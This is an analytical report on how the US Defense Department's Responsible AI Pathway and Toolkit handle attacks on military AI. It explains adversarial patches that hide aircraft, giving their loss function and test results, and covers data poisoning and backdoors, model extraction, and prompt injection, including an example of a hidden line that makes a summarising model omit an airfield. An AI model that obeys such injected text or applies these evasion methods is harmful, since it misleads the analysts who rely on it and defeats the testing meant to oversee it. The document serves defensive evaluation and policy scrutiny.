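# Robustness against attack in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Pathway and Toolkit

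## Attacks on military AI and what counts as an obligation

The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway) and the Responsible AI Toolkit (the Toolkit) describe how the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, should build, buy and use artificial intelligence. The department issued the Pathway in June 2022, and its lead AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), issued the Toolkit in November 2023. Both call for military AI that keeps working when somebody tries to break it. Such a call can be an order or advice, and the difference matters to a program, the department's word for a funded effort to build or buy a system.

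### A patch that hides an aircraft

Finding parked aircraft in overhead photographs is an obvious military use of AI, and researchers have attacked it repeatedly. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, began with a square of random pixels and pasted it onto the aircraft in a set of aerial images. They ran the images through a detector, read off its confidence score for each object, and nudged the pixels in whichever direction lowered the score. The detector itself never changed. Round after round, the procedure reduced this sum:

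L = L_obj + 2.5 · L_tv + 0.01 · L_nps

Here L_obj is the average confidence score over all detected objects. L_tv grows with abrupt color changes between neighboring pixels, which cameras capture badly, and L_nps grows with colors that a printer cannot reproduce. The last two terms are meant to ensure that the patch still works as a physical object.

Lian and colleagues measured average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds aircraft and falls when it raises false alarms, and set the result on untouched images at 100%. With the patch on the aircraft, the score of YOLOv2, an older detector, fell to 6.33%. A patch of random noise left it at 94.19%, so little of the drop came from covering part of the plane. A patch lying beside the aircraft still cut the score to 20.72%. Newer detectors lost less precision. Swin Transformer, for example, kept 73.61% against a patch made specially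 for it.

Those figures come from patches pasted digitally into the images. The team also tested physical patches on scale-model aircraft, and they worked on most of the models from several angles and distances. An earlier study, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), had also used small digital patches to hide whole airplanes from automated detection, and left a trial on real aircraft for later.

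Trials on full-size cars have had mixed results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed patches about 1.2 by 0.8 meters, laid them on car roofs and filmed from roughly 40 and 60 meters up. In a street, the detector's average confidence fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. In a car park, one setup reduced it only to 75%. Strips laid around the car had worked best in software, but did worse than the roof patch once printed. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, detected no effect from printed decals. However, the trial could only rule out success rates above 13.3%, so its result is consistent with the 12.1% rate found in simulation.

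The weakness in the software is well established, but how far it carries over to a real airfield is uncertain. To learn how vulnerable a particular fielded system is, testers have to attack that system and record the results, because published figures can't show this.

### Four kinds of attack

The patch is an example of what researchers call *evasion*, in which the attacker leaves the trained model alone and alters its input. The term also appears in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published in March 2025 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency of the Commerce Department. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. An attack is "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and "black-box" if the attacker has little or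 none. Keeping a model secret protects it only partly, since a patch often works on models it was not made for. In the aircraft experiments, a patch that Lian and colleagues had built against a newer detector, YOLOv5x, still cut YOLOv2 to 8.71%. The patch built against YOLOv2 was much less effective on Swin Transformer, which stayed at 85.98%.

*Data poisoning* happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples. Crude poisoning makes the whole model worse. A subtler form plants a backdoor. The attacker adds a small mark to some training images and gives them a false label, and the model learns to connect the mark with that label. An aircraft detector with a backdoor could perform normally for years and then miss any plane that carried the mark. Developers who train on public data are vulnerable because they control neither the data nor the websites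 that host it.

In *model extraction*, an attacker steals a model by sending it many inputs and using the answers to work out its structure or parameters, or to build a substitute that behaves much the same way. Vassilev and colleagues describe extraction as often a step toward another attack. With a good enough copy, an attacker can refine an adversarial patch before trying it on the original.

*Prompt injection* is an attack on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, so text in the material can act as an instruction. The user can type the hostile text directly, or an attacker can plant it in a document or web page that the model will read later, which is called indirect injection. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarize foreign news reports, and one report contains a hidden line telling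 the model to leave out any mention of a certain airfield. The analyst may never notice the omission. An attack can do more harm when the model can also act, for instance by running code or sending email. Vassilev and colleagues say that no current defense gives full protection, and they suggest designing systems on the assumption that injection will sometimes succeed.

In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter written for the Air Force, a National Academies committee of experts judged that the most likely threats to a military AI system come through conventional cyber access to its data, model or software. Cybersecurity rules are therefore part of the defense against adversarial attack. Under these rules, a named official must grant an authority to operate before a system runs on department networks. But the rules leave a gap for attacks such as a printed patch,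 which needs no access to any network.

### Why ordinary test scores are a poor guide

Developers usually report accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples they kept back from training. For a model f, with inputs x and correct answers y, that is

accuracy = average over (x, y) of [ f(x) = y ]

where the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An opponent changes the sum. If A is the set of alterations the opponent can make, including none, the relevant figure is

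robust accuracy = average over (x, y) of the minimum, over a in A, of [ f(a(x)) = y ]

Robust accuracy counts an example as correct only if the model gets every permitted version of it right, so it can never exceed ordinary accuracy and can be far lower. Of the two patches tested on YOLOv2, the random noise patch lowered the detector's score by about six points and the deliberately chosen one lowered it by nearly ninety-four. Random noise is the sort of disturbance that ordinary testing samples.

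Making a system more accurate does not reliably make it more robust. Vassilev and colleagues describe accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance, and report that systems optimized for accuracy alone tend to do badly on robustness. The best-supported defenses, such as training on adversarial examples, usually reduce accuracy somewhat.

A claim of robustness in a test report means little unless it specifies the attacker, their access, and what they can change. A failed attack shows only that the system resisted that particular attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe how inventors of defenses tested them against weak attacks and published the results, after which others broke the defenses. In one case, Tramèr and colleagues got around thirteen published defenses by designing attacks for each. Specialists have often misjudged their own defenses, so a program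 office's assessment of its own system deserves no more trust than theirs.

Independent testers can miss attacks too. The National Academies committee expected tests on held-out data to catch attacks that push a model's performance below the required level, but not backdoors, because no tester can try every possible trigger. It advised making poisoning hard to carry out, adding a monitor that watches the model in use, and having testers simulate a backdoor to see whether the monitor reacts. It also wanted testers to work closely with red teams, who play the attacker and look for ways to make a system fail.

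### The offices and the founding documents

A program manager runs each program through a program office, which holds the money, writes the contract and is responsible for the schedule. Developmental testers check the system against its specifications while engineers are still building it. Operational testers try it under realistic conditions with the troops who will use it. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational tests of major programs from outside those programs. CDAO sets AI policy and supplies tools, a role it took over in 2022 from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office named in older documents.

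The department's commitments on AI go back to the five AI Ethical Principles it adopted in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, applied them to both combat and non-combat uses. The "reliable" principle comes closest to addressing attacks. It requires each system to have explicit, well-defined uses, and makes the system's "safety, security, and effectiveness" in those uses subject to "testing and assurance" throughout its life.

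That sentence mentions security and testing but does not specify a tester, a standard or an attacker. "Security" could cover evasion and poisoning, but a program could equally take it to mean passwords and patched servers. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, recommended that the department borrow the separate term "robustness" from NIST. The Pathway's glossary had already defined robust AI in a way that covers attacks.

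The Department of Defense (2021) memorandum *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed on May 26, reaffirmed the five principles and set out six tenets, covering governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements, the wider "ecosystem" and the workforce. It also created a Working Council under the JAIC and required the council to write the Pathway, with a first version due in 90 days and a final one in 150, which put the final deadline in October 2021. The Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) is dated June 2022 on its cover.

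### From statute to advice

Documents like these differ in force, and their titles are an unreliable guide to it.

Statutes rank highest. Congress passes them, and no official in the department can set one aside unless its text allows it. Much permanent military law is in Title 10 of the US Code, and the annual defense authorization act adds more.

Directives and instructions, the department's own standing rules, come next. A directive sets policy and is signed by the secretary or deputy secretary. An instruction describes how to carry out policy and is usually signed by a senior official below them. Both bind the military services and the defense agencies, but the department can rewrite or cancel them without asking Congress.

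A signed strategy or memorandum is also an order, at least to the offices it assigns work to. But a strategy mostly sets goals and assigns tasks at headquarters. Until one of those tasks results in an instruction, a contract clause or a test requirement, a program manager three levels down may have nothing to comply with.

Voluntary guidance is not binding on its own. NIST attaches a notice to its taxonomy disclaiming "the force or effect of law", and anyone may ignore the taxonomy without penalty. Such guidance can become binding if a directive orders people to follow it or a contract makes it a condition of payment. A binding document, however, can require little if it consists largely of "should" and "may".

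Rank alone, then, does not settle what a program must do about attack. Five questions get closer, and they apply to any of these documents:

1. Whom does it address? A duty on CDAO is not a duty on a program.
2. Is the action mandatory, or does the text only encourage it?
3. What evidence does it require? A ticked box, a written explanation and the results of an attack on the actual system are very different things.
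4. Who outside the program checks that evidence?
5. What happens on failure? Somebody might withhold money, refuse permission to field the system, or do nothing.

The 2021 memorandum is a good first test case. It is addressed to senior leaders, commanders and agency directors, and it assigns mandatory tasks with deadlines to the JAIC and the Working Council. The evidence it requires consists of plans, reports and a presentation, with no test results, and it gives program managers nothing specific to prove. The JAIC's director must assess and report on progress across the department, but this does not involve checking a particular detector. The council's members include the Inspector General and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose offices do examine programs, but the memorandum gives them only seats on a drafting body and no power over any system. It attaches no consequence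 to a missed deadline or to a model that fails under attack.

The fourth question also defines *self-attestation* as a program's own statement that it has met an expectation, which nobody outside the program has to verify. A mandatory form or a thick file of test results can be self-attestation if no outsider has to read it. A contractor's test report that goes no further than the program office also counts, because that office wants the system delivered. A claim stops being self-attestation when someone who does not answer to the program manager has a duty to examine the evidence. The fifth question covers whether that person can then stop anything, since a reviewer without that power may find the flaw and see the system fielded anyway.

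## The 2022 Implementation Pathway

The department released the Pathway on June 22, 2022, eight months after the final deadline in Kathleen Hicks's 2021 memorandum. Hicks also signed the Pathway. It is 47 pages long, and its core is a list of tasks assigned to offices.

### Sixty-four tasks, few deadlines

The Pathway keeps the memorandum's six tenets and sets a goal for each. It lists 64 numbered tasks under these goals, which the department calls lines of effort. The first digit of a line's number shows which tenet it belongs to, so line 2.1.7 falls under the second, warfighter trust, and line 4.2 under the fourth, requirements validation. Each line has an office of primary responsibility, which must ensure the task gets done.

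CDAO leads the overall effort. Diane Staheli, its responsible AI chief, was to run it, with guidance from Jane Pinelis, whose directorate covered both testing and responsible AI. The tasks had estimated timelines but few firm dates. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) highlighted two deadlines. Within six months, the responsible AI leads in the department's components (the military services, agencies and other large organizations that make it up) had to report any "perceived significant barriers" to CDAO. Within a year, they had to report good examples, best practices, failure modes and ways to reduce risk. One failure mode they could report is a detector missing aircraft that carry a printed patch. But the reporting requirement does not make programs look for such failures, and leads can only report the ones somebody has looked for.

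The pathway addresses adversarial attacks mainly under its warfighter trust tenet. In *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, Smith (2022) summarized the tenets for the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded center at Carnegie Mellon University that was helping CDAO with the work. She lists research and guidance on adversarial attacks alongside operator training, a testing framework and real-time monitoring. The tenet aims to give operators "justified confidence" in their systems. An operator who trusts a detector because it scores well on untouched images has unjustified confidence if the detector fails against an adversarial patch.

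### How the authors describe attack

The Pathway's glossary defines robust AI as AI that keeps working when conditions vary naturally and when an adversary attacks it. This definition removes the doubt about what "security" covers in the five ethical principles.

But because "robust" covers both natural variation and attack, a program could test only for natural variation and still report that its system is robust. Natural variation means fog, glare, a worn sensor or a change of season. A tester can sample it by collecting a few thousand foggy images and counting the errors. An attacker instead searches for the one change that makes the system fail, as the makers of the aircraft patch did.

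Some of the department's own test software makes the mistake easy to make. CDAO's February 2024 briefing, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, lists a tool that tests "model robustness" by simulating realistic changes in sensor input. It lists the libraries of adversarial attacks separately.

The Pathway also warns of adversaries entering the AI supply chain. Most programs start from a model that somebody else trained, add data from contractors or public sources, and run the result on shared software libraries. An adversary can corrupt any of these before the program receives them, for example by planting a backdoor in the training images. Tests on held-out data will probably miss a backdoor, as the National Academies committee warned. To address this risk, a program would need records of where its data and models came from, as well as attack tests on the finished system.

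### The five lines on attack

Line 2.1.2(d) covers tools that detect attacks and alert testers or operators. CDAO is responsible for this task, and the Pathway's testing tasks also include a test plan template and a library of metrics. Detecting an attack is a more modest aim than resisting one. Such a tool might flag part of an image that looks unlike anything in the training data and leave a person to decide whether to trust the model's output. That would fit the National Academies committee's advice to monitor models in use. The task ends once CDAO has supplied the tool, and installing it is up to the program.

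Line 2.1.6(c) assigns research on AI security to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose organization includes the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the department's funder of high-risk research. Programs have no duties under this line, but they may benefit years later if a method works and someone turns it into a usable product.

Line 2.1.7 calls for department-wide guidance on AI security. CDAO lists its Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR), a method for identifying and scoring risks, as the product. Because DAGR is a guide rather than an instruction, it could recommend that every program test for poisoned data but could not require it.

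Line 3.1.1(c) could affect programs more, because it concerns contract clauses that provide for independent government testing. A company selling an aircraft detector may treat the model's parameters and training data as trade secrets. Without such a clause, the government may receive only the finished software and the company's own test report, and its testers would have to attack the model without seeing its parameters. A well-drafted clause could give them access to the model and allow white-box attacks, which are usually a harder test. CDAO's responsible AI team took on drafting the clauses.

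But a clause giving the government a right to independent testing has no effect until a contracting officer puts it in a contract. Even then, it mostly binds the vendor, and a program manager in a hurry could choose not to test. Government testers are independent of the vendor, but if they report only to the program manager, their results are still self-attestation by the program, even if the tests are good.

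Line 4.2 covers testable requirements. Smith describes a process for writing AI requirements that are "testable, operationally relevant, and reusable", with a repository sorted by use case, mission and system architecture. The requirement "The system shall resist adversarial attack" is not testable because it doesn't specify an attacker or a score. A testable version might require a detector to keep 70% of its normal precision against a patch made specifically for that detector. In the aircraft experiments, Swin Transformer would have narrowly met this requirement and YOLOv2 would have fallen far short.

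CDAO could supply examples for line 4.2, but it did not control the requirements. In 2022 the services wrote them, and the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers, approved those for joint programs. Of the five tasks, this one can affect a program most directly, because a program office has to build what its requirement describes and testers measure the system against that requirement. It can make a system more robust against attack only if someone includes that robustness in the requirement.

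### What is left for programs

So far the Pathway looks like a set of orders for offices to produce resources that programs may use or ignore. CDAO's own staff described it similarly. Johnson and Hanna (2024) wrote in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* that the deputy secretary used the document to explain the department's approach, establish the lines of effort, define roles, and direct the department to "build RAI Tools and Capabilities". That list includes no duties for programs. Matthew Johnson was then acting chief of responsible AI, and his team oversaw the Pathway's execution.

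CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* calls the Toolkit, the Pathway's best-known product, its "cornerstone". In an evaluation of CDAO's work on AI policy, the department's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2024), quoted CDAO's description of the Toolkit as a "voluntary process".

However, some of the Pathway's wording is mandatory. Components "must ensure" alignment with the ethical principles, and they can pass that order down the chain of command. Air Force leaders, for example, could meet their own duty by requiring their program managers to test every AI program against attack. Until they do, the order only requires alignment with five short principles, none of which specifies an attacker, a test or a threshold.

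It is harder to dismiss the statement that deployable systems must undergo processes showing that they meet security standards. This duty applies to each system, so whoever is building it has to act, and "showing" requires more than assertion. If the standards covered adversarial patches and poisoned data, and someone outside the program ran the process, this statement alone would mean that programs are not free to ignore such attacks. However, other rules determine what the standards cover and who runs the process. The most familiar process of this kind leads to an authority to operate, and a network security review can approve a detector that a printed patch can fool.

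Line 2.2.3 names program offices, so the tasks are not only for headquarters. But it is not one of the lines on attack, and it does not set a level of robustness that a program's system must reach.

Under the Pathway, programs may not ignore security, because their components must align with the principles and their systems must go through some process. But they can decide for themselves whether and how to address adversarial attack. A program manager who never tested the model against such attacks, but whose system passed an ordinary security review, could fairly claim to have complied with the Pathway.

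A department instruction could have closed that gap, and one was in preparation. In February 2022 the deputy secretary had ordered a directive setting out CDAO's powers, due on June 1, three weeks before the Pathway came out. The DoD Inspector General found that the directive and an accompanying AI instruction were still drafts in June 2024. Officials blamed the delay on the amount of coordination involved and a shortage of policy staff, and said that the lack of policy had caused confusion about CDAO's role. CDAO was still working to issue the instruction when the Inspector General reported that November. The instruction might not have mentioned attack. Without it, CDAO had published a good deal of advice but had no general instruction of its own to cite when a program declined to follow that advice.

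### The argument for flexibility

The Pathway deliberately gives programs this flexibility, which is meant to leave room for new ideas. It avoids "rigid, one-size-fits-all requirements" because projects differ in technical maturity and in the setting where people will use them.

The argument is strong for attacks. A patch test suits an aircraft detector, but not a model that forecasts demand for spare parts, where false maintenance records are the more likely danger, or a chatbot, where the main problem is prompt injection. No single score would suit all three. Methods of attack also change quickly. A rule written in mid-2022 about image patches would have been of little use for the chatbots that spread through offices a year later, and a rule requiring a particular defense might have locked in one that researchers later broke.

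CDAO's testers had learned something similar from helping programs. In its 2024 briefing, CDAO warned, "Your starting metrics will not be the correct metrics", and advised programs to keep revising them. Johnson and Hanna also noted that existing assessment processes can overwhelm a small team, which is a fair worry for six people with a fixed budget.

All of this supports flexibility about what to test and how, but it is a much weaker reason to let a program decide whether anyone tests for attack, or to let it judge the results. A uniform rule could require each program to list its likely attackers, have an outside team attack the system as they would, and send the results to the official who approves fielding. The spare-parts model and the aircraft detector would undergo quite different tests under this rule, so objections to one-size-fits-all requirements would not apply. The rule would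 still burden small projects the most.

CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* later extended the same freedom, letting projects define the measures and thresholds that decide whether they are ready to move on, because they "have the domain expertise to understand what is appropriate". That reasoning is sound for the mission, since an air base commander knows the consequences of a missed aircraft, but weak for adversarial attack. In the 2024 briefing, CDAO listed "lack of maturity and domain knowledge" among the department's AI testers as a key problem. It also proposed "implementing best practices as policy" to give testers more leverage in negotiations, which suggests that it had found advice alone too weak.

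### What the offices had delivered by 2026

As of June 2026, CDAO's public list of resources contained no progress report on the 64 lines of effort, and its newest entries dated from January 2025. The department may well hold more on its internal networks, so a product missing from the list may still exist. But companies bidding for work, and citizens who want to know whether the task was done, have nothing to consult.

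**Test tools.** The most substantial delivery is CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of software libraries for testing AI models. It includes or draws on open-source attack libraries such as IBM's. The presentation *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes a version of the IBM library that the company built with JATIC for military uses such as drones and surveillance. A tester can use it to run adversarial attacks on a model and measure how far performance falls, which is the kind of evidence needed to support a claim of robustness.

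JATIC's scope is narrow. In February 2024 CDAO said it was focusing "entirely on AI Model Testing", starting with image classification and object detection. A fielded system also includes a sensor, a data link and an operator. CDAO named a lack of tools for "operationally-realistic conditions" as one of the main gaps. Users needed a government email address, or one from certain affiliated research centers, to access the tools. CDAO was inviting programs to take part but did not require them to.

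The tools listed in the briefing only partly meet line 2.1.2(d). The Pathway calls for tools that detect an attack and alert somebody. The attack libraries in the briefing help a tester launch attacks and try out defenses before fielding, but none of the tool descriptions mentions alerting an operator to an attack in progress.

**Test plan template and metrics library.** CDAO's public list does not include an AI test plan template. The closest item is a set of test and evaluation strategy frameworks from May 2024. The 2024 briefing had outlined four, covering the model, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it, and operational testing. Operational testing means trying the system on representative missions "against realistic adversaries", so the scheme does include attacks. CDAO called the frameworks a "first step" and promised guidebooks and codebooks with more technical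 depth, but neither is on the 2026 list.

The metrics library is in a similar state. One JATIC library measures dataset similarity, complexity and drift, which could help a tester notice that conditions have changed, but it is not a catalog of scores for robustness against attack. Advice on suitable benchmarks and test metrics for common models is promised for future versions of the CDAO Toolkit.

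Demand for test and evaluation (T&E) tools has continued. In early 2024, Johnson and Hanna gave a "T&E Harness", software that runs a model through a series of tests and records the scores, as an example of a responsible AI tool. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March that defense and intelligence agencies were looking for an evaluation harness that would work on classified and disconnected networks, along with a way to simulate difficult operating conditions. Their search suggests that they did not yet have a finished joint product.

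**Research.** Line 2.1.6(c) has the clearest record of continuing work. DARPA (2025) briefed prospective bidders in March 2025 on its Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) program. On one slide, the agency listed the red-teaming phases of the department's cybersecurity tests and noted that operational testing had no such phases for AI security. It proposed to build a matching sequence, in which testers first identify a system's AI security requirements and the points open to attack, then look for weaknesses with the developers' cooperation, and later attack the system as an adversary would.

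That was almost three years after Hicks signed the Pathway. DARPA was still awarding contracts in February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award under SABER and said that effective techniques for evaluating the vulnerabilities of deployed military AI systems were lacking. DARPA's June 2026 research agenda also covers adversarial robustness. DARPA (2026) based the agenda partly on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and traced it to the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. The Pathway may deserve little credit for this research.

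CDAO produced the *Defense AI Guide on Risk* (DAGR) for line 2.1.7, and its opening description calls it a "voluntary guide". A separate guide on AI cybersecurity from the DoD CIO, the department's chief information officer, tells readers to use it alongside the Toolkit. In August 2026, CDAO's public website still offered AI security advice as questions. One was "Are we conducting regular cybersecurity audits and stress tests", which leaves the reader to decide what counts as a stress test. Department-wide guidance therefore exists, but a program that answered "no" to that question would not have broken any rule by doing so.

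**Contract language.** This task has the longest record of promises. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), from Congress's audit office, found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, no definite plan for writing any and no timeline. In its summary of the Toolkit, CDAO then announced an acquisition toolkit with "standardized contract language" for "the near future". In February 2024, Johnson and Hanna still listed an acquisition version as something to develop.

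By May 2025 CDAO had drafted a decision aid, which was under internal review, and GAO still rated its recommendation "Open – Partially Addressed". The Navy and Air Force were waiting for CDAO to act. The Navy expected to update its own guidance within 90 days of a new CDAO strategy, and the Air Force hoped to finish by January 2026. CDAO's public list in June 2026 includes an overview of acquisition and a one-page summary of its AI marketplace, but no clauses on independent government testing. Individual contracts may well contain such clauses, but only if someone in the program thought to ask for them.

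Even less is public about line 4.2, which covers requirements. CDAO's list includes no repository of reusable AI requirements and no example of a requirement that covers attack. Real requirements for weapons and intelligence systems are often classified or restricted, so the lack of public material is less informative here than for any other line. But CDAO could have published a template with invented numbers, which would have revealed little sensitive information and shown program offices what a testable requirement looks like.

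CDAO, the office behind most of these tasks, has since changed a good deal. It used to report directly to the deputy secretary, who signed the Pathway. In August 2025 the department placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Johnson's slides *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (2025), posted that September, still listed acquisition resources, a portal for sharing assurance tools and red-teaming of the most advanced AI models among his team's activities. By December, DefenseScoop (2025) was describing an "exodus" of senior leaders and technical staff from CDAO over the year. The department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on November 18, 2026, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*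 (2026).

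## The 2023 Toolkit and its SHIELD assessment

CDAO's Toolkit gives programs a long series of questions to answer about an AI project, along with a list of more than 70 tools that help answer them. Department employees could get it as a document in September 2023, MeriTalk reported, and an interactive web version opened to the public on November 14. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* describes this release as a "Minimum Viable Product", a basic first version that the office would keep improving. CDAO built the Toolkit partly on earlier worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, a department office that buys commercial technology.

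The SHIELD assessment is a set of questions named for six activities: set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect through continuous monitoring. "Hone operationalizations" means turning a principle such as "reliable" into something a team can measure. The questions cover seven stages of a project: intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, testing, integration and deployment, and use. A team can start the assessment at any stage, although CDAO recommends starting at the beginning.

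### Attack across the seven stages

At intake, a team that wants to build an aircraft detector would define the task and decide whether AI is feasible. In item 1.4, CDAO asks how the team will identify "compromise or misuse" of the system. A good answer might be that an analyst will regularly count the aircraft in a sample of images and compare the count with the detector's. Item 1.2 covers the senior people who will be accountable for the project's ethical, legal and safety risks.

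During ideation the team writes requirements and assesses risks. The requirements should cover all the conditions the team expects, which could include an enemy putting patches on aircraft. CDAO lists cybersecurity and the supply chain among the risks to consider, alongside privacy, bias, the economy and the environment. For each risk the team chooses a response, such as avoiding, reducing or accepting it, and works out the residual risk. Because the team may accept a risk, it could record that a printed patch would fool its detector and continue without fixing the problem.

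In item 2.5, CDAO asks whether the team has processes for avoiding, identifying and mitigating compromise or misuse. The item also refers the team to an appendix, the responsibility flows questionnaire, which includes a more direct question: "Who is testing the system for possible adversarial attacks?" The team has to answer with a name, which is harder to give without thought than a "yes". The questionnaire also covers who watches for new threats and whether the project has assigned roles for audits by the government or a third party. However, the team can name one of the engineers who built the model as the attack tester.

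In the assessment stage, before development starts, CDAO asks the team where its data came from, who can access it and how the team protects it. The team should also look for irregularities and decide whether they came from human error, a faulty sensor, data processing, or "natural or adversarial perturbation". This review is the best chance in the early stages to catch poisoned training data. The team would probably notice a thousand aircraft labeled as trucks, but it might miss a backdoor.

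The follow-up question is about what mitigations the data needs for "greater accuracy". That is the wrong goal for defending against a backdoor, which need not lower accuracy on ordinary images. CDAO also tells the team to check data it later adds to update the model for the collection and labeling problems it looked for earlier, but the cross-reference leaves out the item on adversarial perturbation.

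Engineers choose a model and build in any defenses during the development and acquisition stage, but CDAO's toolkit has no question about attack at that stage. Item 4.1 includes a question about whether the acquisition requirements cover "access for model auditing", which outside testers would need for a white-box attack. It also lists eleven activities that the program and its vendor should budget for, including user training, model retraining and routine audits, but it does not name adversarial testing. A program that budgets only for the listed activities could reach the testing stage with no money for an attack team.

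For the deployment stage, CDAO asks whether operational testing has shown that the system works in its real setting and on its real hardware, but the question doesn't mention an opponent. CDAO also asks for procedures to audit the sensors, data, model and infrastructure. Once the system is in use, the team should keep its data inputs "valid and secure" and monitor for misuse.

For autonomous weapons, CDAO adds a note to this last stage quoting Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on such weapons. Under the directive, a variant of an approved weapon can need a new senior review if the "expected adversarial countermeasures" have changed substantially. This is the only point in the seven stages where a change in the enemy's methods can force a program to stop for outside approval. The requirement comes from the directive, so it applies whether or not a program uses the Toolkit.

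### What item 5.1 covers

Stage 5 deals with attack most fully. In item 5.1, CDAO asks whether the system and its components have "been tested for robustness against" four groups of problems:

- disturbances to the input, whether natural or adversarial
- adversarial attack
- data poisoning, or drift, which means a gradual change in the data or in how the model performs
- human error, and unintended or malicious use

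This covers evasion and poisoning, and prompt injection would fit under adversarial attack. CDAO also asks whether the team has tested every part of the system, including the sensor and the environment, both separately and together. That is a good idea for an aircraft detector, since a patch that fools the camera might not fool a radar, and only a test of the combined system would show whether the radar corrects the camera's error.

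But three of the four groups put an accident and an attack on the same line, which repeats the problem with the Pathway's definition of "robust". The line on poisoning is the worst because its two halves are joined by "or", so a team that has done a routine check for model drift can truthfully answer "yes" without having looked for poisoned data. The second group, adversarial attack, has its own line, so it is harder to avoid.

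The wording "been tested" also doesn't specify whether a contractor, the program's own engineers or an outside red team did the testing. The question doesn't cover which attack they used, how much they knew about the model, or how it scored, so a system that failed every test would still count as tested.

CDAO then asks *how* the team has tested the system for performance, safety, security and other qualities. This question is better worded because it requires a description, although "security" is as vague here as in the ethical principles.

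CDAO also recommends red-teaming and bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws) "if applicable". Item 5.1 includes no test of when red-teaming applies, so the team decides. Red-teaming seems clearly applicable to an aircraft detector, since an enemy has an obvious reason to hide aircraft from it, but a program manager short of money could still skip red-teaming without giving a reason. CDAO also suggests fuzzing, in which testers feed software large numbers of odd or malformed inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzing is good at finding ordinary bugs, but it does not replace testing by an attacker who adjusts a patch step by step against the model.

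### Two programs with the same answer

In this invented example, programs A and B have built identical systems to decide whether an aerial image contains an aircraft. As a defense, a filter in each system blurs the image slightly before it reaches the model, to spoil any printed patch. Each system is right on 940 of 1,000 untouched images, an accuracy of 94%.

Program A's engineer downloads a standard attack and runs it at its default settings. The engineer has not configured the software to account for the filter, so the attack produces patches that work against the model without the filter. When the engineer pastes these patches into the images and runs the whole system, the filter blurs them, most stop working, and accuracy falls only to 90%.

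Program B brings in a separate team and gives it full details of the system. The team includes the filter in its calculations and keeps only patterns that still fool the model after blurring. It tries 20 patches on each image and counts the image as correct only if the system gets the untouched version and all 20 patched versions right. Accuracy falls to 31%.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
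| Accuracy on untouched images | 94% | 94% |
| Attack used | Standard, ignores the filter | Designed to get past the filter |
| Accuracy under attack | 90% | 31% |
| Answer to 5.1 on adversarial attack | Yes | Yes |

Both answers are true. The systems are identical, so the gap of 59 points comes entirely from the testers. Testers can try only some of the alterations that count toward robust accuracy. For any set of attacks, if an image counts as correct only when the system also gets the untouched version right,

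robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried ≤ accuracy on untouched images

Program A has therefore learned only that its system's robust accuracy is 90% or less. Program B has learned that its system's is 31% or less. The same limit applies to A's system, though nobody at Program A knows it. If both programs volunteered their scores, a reader who didn't know how they had tested would prefer A's system. The figures are made up, but Program B's attackers got past the filter much as Tramèr's team broke published defenses.

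A careful program can add a full test report to its "yes", but experience with the older worksheets suggests that many would not. *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review* reports that some vendors' first answers were too short to judge whether the program was in compliance. CDAO could have dealt with much of this by asking who attacked the system, which version they attacked, what they knew about it and what the result was.

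Such a question would have been practical in 2023, because DARPA (2021) had already announced a public collection of testing tools. The collection included Armory, a testbed where researchers can run known attacks against a defense, change the scenario and run them again. Bruce Draper, who managed the research program behind the tools, said that trust in a system often comes from knowing it was "tested by a skilled evaluator with the right tools and data". Item 5.1 has no place to record who tested the system or which tools and data they used.

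Even Program B's result will go out of date. The Department of Defense (2025), in a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, warned that test teams struggle to generalize from particular tests, partly because models can be sensitive to small changes in input and developers keep changing the systems. If Program B retrains its model next month, neither its 31% nor its "yes" will describe the system any longer. CDAO tells projects to update their documentation as they go, but nothing in a one-word answer shows readers that it needs updating.

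### Concerns, roles and gates

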